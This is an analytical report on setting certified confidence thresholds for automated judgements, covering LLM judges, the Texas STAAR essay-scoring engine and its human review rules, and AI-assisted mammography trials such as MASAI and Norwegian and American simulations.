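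*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) puts these methods into a general framework. Each threshold is presumed too risky unless the calibration data provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. One demonstration used 5,000 labelled photographs to choose among 1,001 thresholds for an image classifier, with a 15% limit on errors among accepted images and 90% confidence. The Bonferroni correction would have required each threshold to pass at about the 0.01% level. Fixed-sequence testing did considerably better than Bonferroni across the paper's experiments.

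Another of their examples resembles the proposal about narrow intervals. From 15,784 survey records, they trained one model to predict a household's medical spending and a second to estimate the first model's error. The system gave a prediction only when the estimated error was below a limit, which they set using 3,946 calibration records. A school could set a limit on interval width in the same way, by testing a series of limits on human-scored essays and keeping one only if the upper bound on errors among the released essays was low enough.

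*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) applies the same idea in medicine. It relaxes a threshold step by step and stops just before the first one whose upper bound is too high. If no threshold passes, it selects no patients. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, the system likewise doesn't qualify to work alone if no threshold meets the limits, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

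These rules don't work if the signal is too coarse. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, asked a small model to rate its own answers and got only 8 different values across 10,705 answers. A threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly all the answers, and 82% of those were right, only slightly more than the 80% for all answers. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. At the same threshold, it accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. They acknowledge that their own thresholds come from a validation sample with no upper bound.

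### Results with LLM judges

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls these methods mature and names two recent papers that apply them to LLM judges. The better known is *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), in which the judges decide which of two texts people would prefer. The guarantee covers how well their choices agree with people's.

In one method, a cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case moves to a stronger model, and if the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. To measure confidence, the researchers show a model a few examples of one annotator's preferences, repeat this for five annotators and average the resulting probabilities. They set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled cases and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.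 They set δ, the allowed probability of missing the target, to 0.1, so at least 90% of the splits should meet the target.

| Data and target agreement | Method | Release rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, release at 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | GPT-4, threshold from observed errors | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Cascade with upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
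| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4, release at 85% confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | GPT-4, threshold from observed errors | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Cascade with upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Releasing cases at 85% confidence almost never gave 85% agreement on the chatbot answers, because GPT-4 was overconfident. Setting the threshold from observed errors worked better but still met the target only about half the time. This is as expected when the observed error rate only just meets the limit, since the true rate is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Using the upper bound fixed this while releasing only slightly fewer cases, but the cascade also uses extra models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

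Jung and colleagues also collected new human judgements on the chatbot answers. People agreed with each other 90% of the time on cases the system released and 82% of the time on those it held back, so the cases a reviewer would receive are also harder for people to judge.

A judge that picks the best of ten answers is harder to certify, because its probability is spread over more options. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, split the task into two stages. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that should, 90% of the time, contain the answer people prefer. The judge then picks from the shortlist, but only when its confidence is high enough to keep the error rate at this stage below 10%. The target is 81% agreement with people (0.9 × 0.9).

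With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two-stage method released 64% to 72% of cases across four datasets and met the target in 95% to 97% of splits. The one-stage version with the same confidence measure released 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of splits. Without selection, the judge agreed with people 54% to 60% of the time.

One reason for caution about these results is the same gap as in the example of 1,000 essays. The 90% for the shortlist is an average over all cases, and the shortlist could be wrong more often in the cases the judge releases. The 81% is guaranteed only if higher confidence does not go with more shortlist misses. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on their data and found support for it.

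Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For the one-stage method on summaries, average agreement was 85%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across splits. With that average and spread, agreement could fall below 81% in at most about one split in six, yet the paper reports that it did in nearly one in four. The theory doesn't predict such a failure either, because fixed-sequence testing remains valid in any order chosen in advance, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. A poor order only reduces the number of cases released. The two-stage method may still be better, but how much better it is remains doubtful. Li and colleagues also did not test ratings on a scale, which essay scorers produce.

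*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to checking facts. Its judge model assesses whether an answer to a general-knowledge question is right. If its confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again, and if its confidence is still low, it gives no verdict. The table shows how many verdicts it released when Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, both answered the questions and judged the answers. Each dataset had 2,000 questions, half of them used for calibration.

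| Permitted error rate | TriviaQA, easier questions | HotpotQA, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |

At a 5% limit, people would have to check 88% of the easier answers and all the harder ones. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the method will reduce the amount of human checking. If the judge can't separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones, the method stays within the limit by releasing almost nothing. More labelled cases help somewhat. On the harder questions with a 15% limit, increasing the number of calibration questions from 200 to 1,000 raised the release rate from 25% to 49%.

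The average error rate stayed within the limit in every setting. But the formal guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, and the main results come from searching many pairs for the one that released the most cases. Badshah and colleagues also report a version with a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for this search. To rely on the guarantee, a hospital would need that version or a fresh set of cases to certify the chosen pair.

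### Fixed thresholds and percentages of a batch

A certified threshold is fixed, so the number of cases that need review varies from day to day. Many essays may fall below the threshold one day and few the next, which makes it harder to schedule human raters.

Measurement Incorporated, which scores American school tests, uses a system that sends a person roughly the 10% of answers in each batch with the lowest confidence. Answers arrive over several weeks, and setting a single cut-off for all the answers to a question would mean waiting until they had all arrived.

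The two rules chose mostly the same answers (kappa 0.90 to 0.98) on ten questions from tests in grades 3 to 8, with around 71,000 to 74,000 answers each. On the question with the lowest agreement, the single cut-off would have released about 600 of the 6,800 answers chosen by the batch rule. Such close agreement is good evidence that the batches were similar, but the comparison did not involve human scores, so it doesn't show that either rule finds wrong scores. The single cut-off also had no guaranteed error rate, because it was set at the lowest tenth of the whole population.

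The two rules give different results when a whole batch is hard. Suppose the engine scores two batches of 1,000 answers each and is wrong on 5% of answers above a fixed confidence threshold and 30% of those below it. The ordinary batch has 100 answers below the threshold, while the hard batch, perhaps from schools that taught the topic in an unusual way, has 400.

| Batch and rule | Reviewed | Released | Wrong among released |
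|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, either rule | 100 | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Hard, fixed threshold | 400 | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Hard, lowest 10% | 100 | 900 | 120 (13%) |

Under the percentage rule, 300 answers in the hard batch skip human review, though the rule would have sent them to a person if they had been in the ordinary batch. So whether a student's answer gets a human reader depends partly on the other answers in its batch. In a very easy batch, the rule instead sends raters answers that hardly need review.

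A fixed threshold is safer here, but only if a given confidence level corresponds to the same error rate in both batches. An engine that has never seen the unusual material could be confident and wrong, and a certificate based on ordinary answers would not cover such errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a single threshold set for the whole population. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the threshold broke the per-group error limit in 47% of trials. The paper attributes this to the method controlling average risk rather than risk for the worst-off group, so more calibration data would not solve the problem.

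A testing company can combine the two rules by reviewing every answer whose confidence score is below a certified threshold. If those answers make up less than 10% of a batch, it also reviews the ones with the next lowest confidence scores to keep its raters busy. The hard batch would need 400 reviews. If the company has raters for only 100, it can hire more or report the scores late, but releasing the other 300 without review would break its certified error limit.

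## Texas school tests, where most written answers get only a machine score

Texas sends the answers its engine scores with the least confidence to people, using a percentile rule much like Measurement Incorporated's. It also sends them a random sample and any answers selected by several fixed rules. The state test, STAAR, has included an essay in every grade since a redesign in 2023. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers that year, and officials expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when the engine took over most of the scoring, according to The Texas Tribune.

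The best evidence on the system is a report from the Texas Education Agency on the spring 2024 reading tests. Cambium Assessment, which makes the engine, prepared the analysis, so it isn't independent. The agency doesn't appear to have published an equivalent for 2025 or 2026.

### How the answers reach a person

Each test had two short questions and an essay. One short question, worth one point, asked students to rewrite a sentence or more. The other, worth up to two points, tested whether they understood a passage. The essay could earn up to six points for ideas and four for conventions.

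The engine scored all 9,690,388 answers, and the system then applied four rules in order:

1. Answers that are blank, too short, mostly copied or otherwise unscorable under a fixed rule get a zero and go no further.
2. About 10% of the rest go to human scorers at random.
3. Answers that the engine marks as unusual go to expert scorers.
4. Answers whose confidence is below the 10th percentile go to human scorers.

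| Reason for human scoring | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| All three | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The other 6.95 million answers got only a machine score.

When a person scored an answer, that score replaced the engine's. The scorers did not see the engine's score, so their agreement with it is independent evidence of its accuracy. In the human-scored group, two people read every essay. One person read each short answer, and a second read about a quarter of them. An expert settled any disagreement on a short answer and any gap of more than one point on an essay.

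### Predicting a mismatch

The confidence figure comes from a second model trained on human scores, the approach that Cong and colleagues tested on science answers. Texas uses probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome here is whether the engine's score matches the final human score:

P(match) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)

The x values describe the engine's output for an answer, and the b values are weights estimated from human-scored answers. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 1 gives an 84% chance of a match, and a sum of −0.5 gives 31%. The system then converts the result into a percentile.

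This model predicts only whether the scores match, so an answer the engine may have misscored by one point can get the same confidence as one it may have misscored by four. For essays, the system builds separate models for ideas and conventions, puts both results on a common scale and adds them, so high confidence in one can offset low confidence in the other. An essay whose confidence is two standard deviations below average for ideas and two above for conventions gets an average total, and it could be released even though the engine's ideas score is doubtful.

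Texas also retrains the engine on the current year's answers. The first version learns from earlier years' field tests, which took place in 2022 for all eight essays. After testing closed, Cambium retrained the engine on some of the human scores from the random sample and used the new version to rescore every answer. This aims to make the training answers more like the ones the engine has to score, which is sensible.

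Some of the retraining samples were small. For the grade 10 essay, Cambium had 2,515 responses and held out 376 of them to test the engine. It used the same 376 to train the confidence model and set the percentiles, so about 38 responses determined where the lowest tenth began.

An answer goes to a person if either version of the engine scores it with low confidence. If each version flagged a tenth of the answers, the two together could flag at most a fifth. But 24.3% of live grade 7 essays went to people for low confidence, so at least one version must have flagged more than a tenth. This is probably because the retraining data consisted mostly of answers on which both human readers had agreed. Those answers are easier to score, so a threshold that flags the least confident tenth of them flags more than a tenth of ordinary answers. The result was extra review, whereas a threshold set on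 unusually hard answers would have led to too little.

### A second opinion on short answers

The table shows exact agreement on the short answers, with every question counting equally. The last row is an estimate explained below.

| | One-point questions | Two-point questions | All short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and human, random sample | 95.7% | 78.5% | 87.1% |
| Two humans, random sample | 93.9% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
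| Engine and human, low confidence | 84.7% | 60.4% | 72.5% |
| Two humans, low confidence | 88.5% | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Engine and human, released (estimate) | 98% | 83% | 90% |

In the random sample, the engine matched the final human score slightly more often than two human scorers matched each other. The comparison favours the engine a little, because an expert had settled some of the final scores. In the low-confidence sample, the engine matched the final score less often than the two scorers matched each other, so the confidence model finds answers that the engine scores badly.

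People also disagree more on low-confidence answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that these answers are often on the border between two scores. Human review changed about 27.5% of the low-confidence scores, but a second person would have changed 21.1% of the first person's scores. The net gain is 6.4 percentage points, or about one extra match with a second person's score for every 16 answers that people read.

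The gain from human review varies widely by question. On the two-point question in grade 10, the engine matched the human score on 59.6% of low-confidence answers, compared with 76.6% for two people, so review was clearly worthwhile. On the one-point question in grade 9, the figures were 95.1% for the engine and 94.6% for two people, so the 75,321 readings made almost no difference. Texas might have done better to use them on the two-point question in grade 4, where the same kind of estimate as in the table suggests that only about 76% of the released answers would have matched a human score. The percentile rule doesn't allow this shift, because it sends readers roughly the lowest-confidence tenth of answers to each question, however well the engine does on that question overall.

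### Essays that divide the readers

Human agreement fell even further on essays. Two readers gave the same mark 66% of the time on average in the random sample and 55% of the time in the low-confidence sample. The engine's two models matched a reader on 52% and 55% of the low-confidence essays, about as often as a second reader did.

That comparison slightly understates the reliability of the human score, because a student's score is the sum of two readers' marks. Texas has no figure for how well two pairs of readers would agree, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimate. If the correlation between two readers is r, the correlation between the totals from two pairs is 2r/(1 + r). The table applies this formula to the average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which behaves much like a correlation when readers are equally strict.

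| Average QWK | Random sample | Low-confidence sample |
|---|---|---|
| One reader and another | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| One pair and another (estimate) | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Engine and a pair | 0.86 | 0.60 |

If a second pair of readers scored a low-confidence essay, they would therefore often disagree with the first pair, almost as often as with the engine. QWK falls partly because the scores on these essays vary less, which lowers the measure even when the errors stay the same size. But exact agreement also falls, which shows that these essays are harder to score.

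Human review helps more when the engine consistently scores too high or too low. On the conventions score in grade 9, low-confidence essays averaged 2.27 out of 4 from human readers and 1.83 from the engine. The two human readers had almost identical averages, so the gap is unlikely to come from one harsh or lenient group of readers. Students whose essays went to people gained nearly half a point on average, even though the readers often disagreed about individual essays.

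### The released answers

The report gives no agreement rate for released answers alone, but the agency could calculate one. The random draw comes before the confidence rule, so the sample includes roughly half a million short answers that would otherwise have been released, and people scored all of them.

Without that calculation, the published figures allow an estimate. About 19% of the short answers that the engine could score had low confidence. If x is the agreement rate for the rest, then

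87.1% = 0.19 × 72.5% + 0.81 × x

which gives an x of about 90%. This assumes that low-confidence answers in the random sample match human scores as often as the ones sent to people for low confidence. It also gives each question equal weight, although some had more answers than others. About a fifth of the short answers in the random sample had also helped train the engine, which may have raised its agreement there.

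On these assumptions, the low-confidence fifth contained about 40% of the mismatches, and the other 60% were among the released answers, which nobody would normally check. A person would have scored more than 400,000 of the released short answers differently. The same calculation suggests that two people would agree on only about 86% of the released answers, so by this measure, releasing them did no harm compared with having one person read each.

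The 90% average also combines one-point questions, where the estimated agreement among released answers is 98%, with two-point questions, where it is 83%. A school that saw only the average would expect far too many errors on one-point questions and too few on two-point questions.

The essay results are more worrying. In the random sample, the engine's ideas score differed from the human score by more than a point on 12.2% of grade 10 essays. By a similar calculation, the figure for released essays is around 10.5%, or more than 30,000 students. Low-confidence essays made up about 15% of the total and contained only about 27% of the gaps larger than a point, so most of these gaps get no human review under the confidence rule. Pairs of human readers would also differ by more than a point on some essays, so not all of the 30,000 scores are engine errors.

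The report also gives agreement for seven overlapping groups, including Black, Latino and White students and those still learning English. Every question except the two-point one in grade 10 met the agency's standards in every group. On that question, the engine fell too far behind human agreement for boys and for English learners. These results also come from the random sample, so they do not show whether the released answers from one group contain more errors than those from another.

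### Zeros that nobody checks

The agreement figures leave out answers that got a zero under the first rule. In grade 3, these were about 16% of essays, or some 56,000. Most of them, 9.6% of all grade 3 essays, had eight words or fewer. Another 5.4% were mostly copied from the passage, the question or the directions. An answer of more than 30 characters written mainly in Spanish on the English test also gets a zero under this rule. People score every answer on the separate Spanish test.

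The random sample also excludes these essays. It contained 8.5% of all grade 3 essays, almost exactly a tenth of those left after the first rule.

Many of the zeros are surely right, since a five-word answer isn't an essay. The copying rule, which applies when 80% of an answer exactly matches the source material, is less certain. Human scorers use their code for copying when an answer lacks "any original writing". A pupil who copies four sentences and adds one of her own could therefore get a zero under the rule but a point or two from a person. The agency set the rules using 2023 data and its own judgement of what the rubric requires, but the 2024 report includes no human scores for these answers.

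Texas has human scores for a similar rule, which requires a person to read any answer made up mostly of words new to the engine before the answer is released. In spring 2024, people read about 65,000 such answers and gave 97% to 100% of them a zero, depending on the question. The agency now suggests it could stop this human review, and the scores are decent evidence for doing so. Having people score a few hundred of the copied essays would provide the same kind of evidence for the copying rule.

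Scores of zero had already caused the first public dispute about the engine. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that roughly 8 in 10 written answers in second-year high school English got a zero in the autumn 2023 tests, compared with about a quarter in the spring round, which people had scored. The agency replied that most students who take the test in autumn are retaking it after a low score.

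The spring 2024 figures offer some support for the agency, because they compare engine and human scores for the same answers. On all eight essays, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did. In grade 5, it gave 38% of essays a zero, compared with 47% for people. This doesn't show what happened in the autumn, when the students and questions were different, but it makes it unlikely that the engine is generally more likely than people to give zeros, at least on essays that the first rule lets through.

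### What Dallas found

Dallas's school district asked for rescores of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, and about 43% gained points. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and scores rose on 35% of them, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At Thomas Jefferson High School, scores rose on 22 of the 59 tests submitted. Seven students went from failing to passing, which let one of them stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

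The 35% and 43% figures can't be read as error rates, because the district chose which tests to send in. It had good reason to pick ones that looked too low, since it pays $50 whenever a score stays the same, which came to about $176,000 for the 2025 requests. Some of the original scores may also have come from people, since the agency told another district that requests had involved both human and machine scores. And a rescore can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, so the figures count every higher second score as a correction and don't show any lower ones.

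The last of these has a surprisingly large effect. In spring 2024, the engine and human readers gave different ideas scores to half of the grade 10 essays, and the human score was higher about as often as it was lower. If a district had picked grade 10 essays at random and had them rescored, about a quarter of the ideas scores would therefore have gone up, along with some of the conventions scores. A rise in 35% of hand-picked tests is not much more than ordinary disagreement would produce.

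The third-grade results are harder to dismiss as ordinary disagreement between scorers. Of the roughly 450 tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring in 2025, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained four points or more on a 10-point scale. Ordinary disagreement seldom produces changes that large. In spring 2024, the engine and human readers differed by more than a point on only about 7% of grade 3 essays for each of the two scores. So around 180 Dallas children probably got badly wrong scores. These could be nearly all the severe errors in the district or a small part of them, and the rescoring requests are not enough to tell. It would help to know how many of these essays originally received a zero under the first rule.

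State officials make a similar mistake in the other direction when they stress how few tests gained points. By the end of July 2025, scores had changed on nearly 6,200 of the about 21,600 tests that districts submitted for rescoring. Those 6,200 are 0.2% of the more than 3 million tests taken, but nobody rescored the tests that districts did not submit. The random sample is much better evidence than either figure, because neither a district nor the agency chose the answers in it.

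The requests also came up in court, where several districts had sued the state's education commissioner, partly over machine scoring. The districts lost in July 2025. The court's chief justice, Scott Brister, wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. His point is fair for a one-point difference but less convincing for a third grader's essay that gains four points. It also applies equally to the agreement figures that the state uses to defend the engine. LegiPlex describes a 2025 bill that would have allowed machine scoring only after an independent body had evaluated it.

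### Rescoring without a request

A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring of certain reading tests that fall close to the next performance level, starting in the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency began early, with the high school tests of December 2025, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency also sends districts the original and new scores for the essays it rescores (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

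Such data would be more useful than the results of requests, because a rule selects the essays. They would still cover only students just below a boundary. If an essay's score is a point too high and the student just passes as a result, the essay is not rechecked.

A larger regrading in 2026 gave credit to about 27,200 students after content experts reviewed answers of a word, a number or a short phrase, The Texas Tribune reported. The agency gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". The review covered more than 1.6 million exams, and 1.7% of them gained points. The agency said its scoring engine had not graded any of the changed answers, so the 27,200 should not be added to the Dallas figures.

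### The fault in Massachusetts

A technical fault caused the wrong Massachusetts scores of 2025, which were spread across 145 districts and affected an average of only one or two students in each. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* describes how the errors were found. The state gives districts preliminary results each year and time to report anything that looks wrong. The teacher in Lowell reported her students' scores in mid-July. Cognia, the testing contractor, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others, and had fixed the problem by early August.

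Sending low-confidence scores to human reviewers may not catch a fault like this. A confidence model is trained to predict which answers the engine tends to score inaccurately when it is working normally, but a technical failure can give a zero to an essay that is easy to score. Reviewers checking a random sample could catch the fault if they investigated every very large gap, such as a six from a human and a zero from the machine, instead of tracking only the overall agreement rate.

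The early release of results worked because teachers could compare an essay with its score and knew what their students could do. This is a useful safeguard, but a district that sees only one odd score can easily attribute it to a student having a bad day.

### Tests with machine scores alone

Some states are further reducing the share of scoring done by people. New Jersey has relied more on automated scoring and moved away from having both a machine and a person evaluate each piece of writing, according to Government Technology.

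Some commercial language tests use only machine scores. The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept from foreign applicants, scores candidates' writing and speech by machine. Such a test can still agree very closely with human raters in a validation study, but its publisher gets no human scores from live tests unless it separately pays people to mark a sample. The Texas system routinely produces more than 900,000 human scores for randomly chosen answers, enough to retrain the engine and to show where it does badly on that year's questions.

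## Medical screening with fewer human readers or none

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have randomly assigned people to more or less human reading and then tracked who became ill. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in which Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, tested giving most mammograms one reader instead of two. A person still read every mammogram. The evidence for having no reader at all is more limited, and much of it comes from simulations.

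### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without software. In the other group, one radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those that the Transpara software scored 10.

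The software also helped the remaining radiologists, who could see the score when they read the image. On mammograms scored 8 or above, they could switch on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first reading the image without them. The highest-scoring 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 39% of them.

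Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that a low score would make them less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score would make a tumour harder to overlook. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, add that only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The software failed to score 0.7% of mammograms, and those got the standard reading.

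| | Software with one or two readers | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

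The number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44.2%. That figure doesn't measure hours, and a reading may take more or less time when the software has marked the image.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and are usually more aggressive than those found at screening. Counting the cancers found at screening would not have been enough, because a programme can raise that number by detecting slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm.

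MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it aimed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. In a group the size of the control group, that is about 19 extra interval cancers, or one for every 2,800 women. They chose the margin by weighing how much harm the saved reading could justify, since statistical theory does not dictate a number.

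Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 between the two interval cancer rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

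The trial also met its main target only narrowly. By the standard formula for such a ratio, 84 interval cancers in the software group instead of 82 would have put the upper limit at about 1.21, and the trial would have missed the target. The narrow margin doesn't make the result wrong, but the trial falls well short of proving that software reduces interval cancers.

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. It was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the software group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the control group, and a gap this wide would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.031).

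Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, but the totals were 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group. Many of the 65 cancers missing from the control group's total are probably still there and could be found at the next screening round. Others might never have been discovered, in which case finding them did the women in the software group no good. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point, because the software group had 58 more invasive cancers of 20 mm or smaller and no increase in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so.

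Some results were worse with the software. Screening in the software group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives a sensitivity for in-situ cancer of 90.7% with software and 91.8% without. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

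### The reader who remained

MASAI is good evidence for using one reader instead of two for mammograms that this software scores from 1 to 9, when that reader can see the score and any marks. This holds at least in a Swedish programme with one make of X-ray machine and low recall rates. MASAI provides no direct evidence about what would have happened if nobody had read the low-scoring images.

It also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. AuntMinnie reports that the Swedish team now plans to run the software on the control group's mammograms, which would show how unaided radiologists performed on images with low and high scores.

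Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found. If MASAI was similar, roughly a tenth of the cancers that screening could find were in the images that only one person read.

That person also had information the software lacked. In the software group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls happened because a woman reported a symptom, such as a lump. A clinic that left low-scoring mammograms unread would need another way to act on those reports, because some of those women would not be recalled based on the image alone.

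MASAI's reduction in reading work depends on starting with two readers per mammogram, which is normal in Europe. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that the remaining savings there would come from reading faster or leaving some exams unread. So American clinics can't cut readings as MASAI did without leaving some exams with no human reader, which MASAI didn't test.

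A specialist will still see every scan in England's trial of nearly 700,000 women, so it won't settle whether screening can work with no human reader. The trial began in November 2026, has a £10 million budget and will enrol women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a 30-site test of whether software can replace the second reader.

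### A low risk is not a small uncertainty

In MASAI, the number of readers depended on risk, while under the proposal from Sheng and colleagues it would depend on the width of an interval. A low Transpara score means an image looks less suspicious than most others, but it does not measure how reliable that assessment is.

Suppose software estimates each woman's risk of cancer and puts a range around the estimate. The invented figures below give the risk per 1,000 women. The risk rule assigns a second reader when the estimate is high, and the width rule sends an image to a person when the range is wider than 50.

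| Mammogram | Estimate | Range | Risk rule | Width rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 2 | 1 to 3 | One reader | No review |
| Tissue partly hidden by an implant | 2 | 0 to 90 | One reader | Review |
| Obvious tumour | 950 | 930 to 970 | Two readers | No review |

The risk rule treats the first two women alike, even though the software could barely assess the second. The width rule sends the second woman's mammogram for review, but it skips review for the woman with an obvious tumour because there is little doubt about her result. That might be acceptable if the clinic automatically recalled her, but if "no review" meant "no further action", her tumour would go untreated. A sensible rule for leaving mammograms unread would require both a low risk estimate and a range whose upper end is also low.

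Rare diseases also make coverage misleading. For a yes-or-no outcome, a conformal set can contain "cancer", "no cancer" or both. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses Norwegian data in which 7,789 examinations were followed by a cancer diagnosis, either at screening or before the next round. A program that always answered "no cancer" would have had 99.2% coverage on those data and missed every cancer.

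Calibrating separately on the women with cancer makes the target apply to them. On the Norwegian data, a target of about 90% would have allowed the software to leave 70% of examinations unread, because those examinations contained 9.4% of the known cancers.

### A million Norwegian mammograms

Hovda and colleagues tried several thresholds besides 70%. Their examinations came from ten centres between 2004 and 2021, and two radiologists had independently read each one at the time. The researchers scored the images with commercial software from the German company Vara, then counted how many of the cancers the radiologists had found would have been missed if nobody had read the lowest-scoring images.

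The last two columns below are calculated from their counts. The final column covers only the images that each looser threshold adds to the unread group.

| Share left unread | Cancers lost, out of 5,977 found at screening | Average loss among unread images | Loss among the images just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 1 in 24,200 | 1 in 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
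| 90% | 423 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 460 |

The averages make the looser thresholds look better than they are. In the earlier example with invented costs, a reading cost $10, recalls of healthy women added $15 and a missed cancer counted as $100,000. Two readings would cost $35, including recalls, and would be worth paying for if they found at least one cancer in about 2,900 images.

The images between the 50% and 70% thresholds contain one detectable cancer in every 2,400, so at these prices the clinic should have people read them and leave only the lowest half unread. A clinic that looked only at the average loss at the 70% threshold, which is 1 in 6,700, would leave these images unread too.

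With 70% of images unread, estimated sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to just over 75%. Of the 107 cancers that would have been missed, 91 were invasive, and in 12 cases both radiologists had rated the image as at least moderately suspicious.

The software might offset some of the losses by catching cancers that the radiologists missed. Vara's system gives a second score, called a safety net, that flags the most suspicious images. The top 1% included 147 women who later had an interval cancer, and in 96 of those cases neither radiologist had sent the image to a consensus meeting. If the meetings had acted on all 96, the gain would nearly have matched the loss of 107.

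The people receiving the flags probably wouldn't have acted on all of them. The other 51 women left without a diagnosis even though their images had gone to a consensus meeting, and 21 of them had also been recalled for further tests. A flag helps only if the people who receive it agree that something is wrong, so the safety net could have added at most 96.

### An American simulation and its assumption

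Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran a similar exercise on 114,229 mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. They used Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. Doctors had diagnosed cancer in 864 cases. Among the cancers the software would miss, the paper usefully separates those that radiologists had also missed from those they had caught.

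| | Risk threshold 0.05 | Risk threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The paper's abstract estimates "no additional missed cancers" at the lower threshold. This depends on radiologists finding some tumours that they would otherwise have missed, which might happen because they would have fewer images to read and a higher proportion of those would show cancer. The images that people would still read included 129 such tumours. If radiologists found 30% of them, they would detect about 39 extra cancers, more than the 30 lost.

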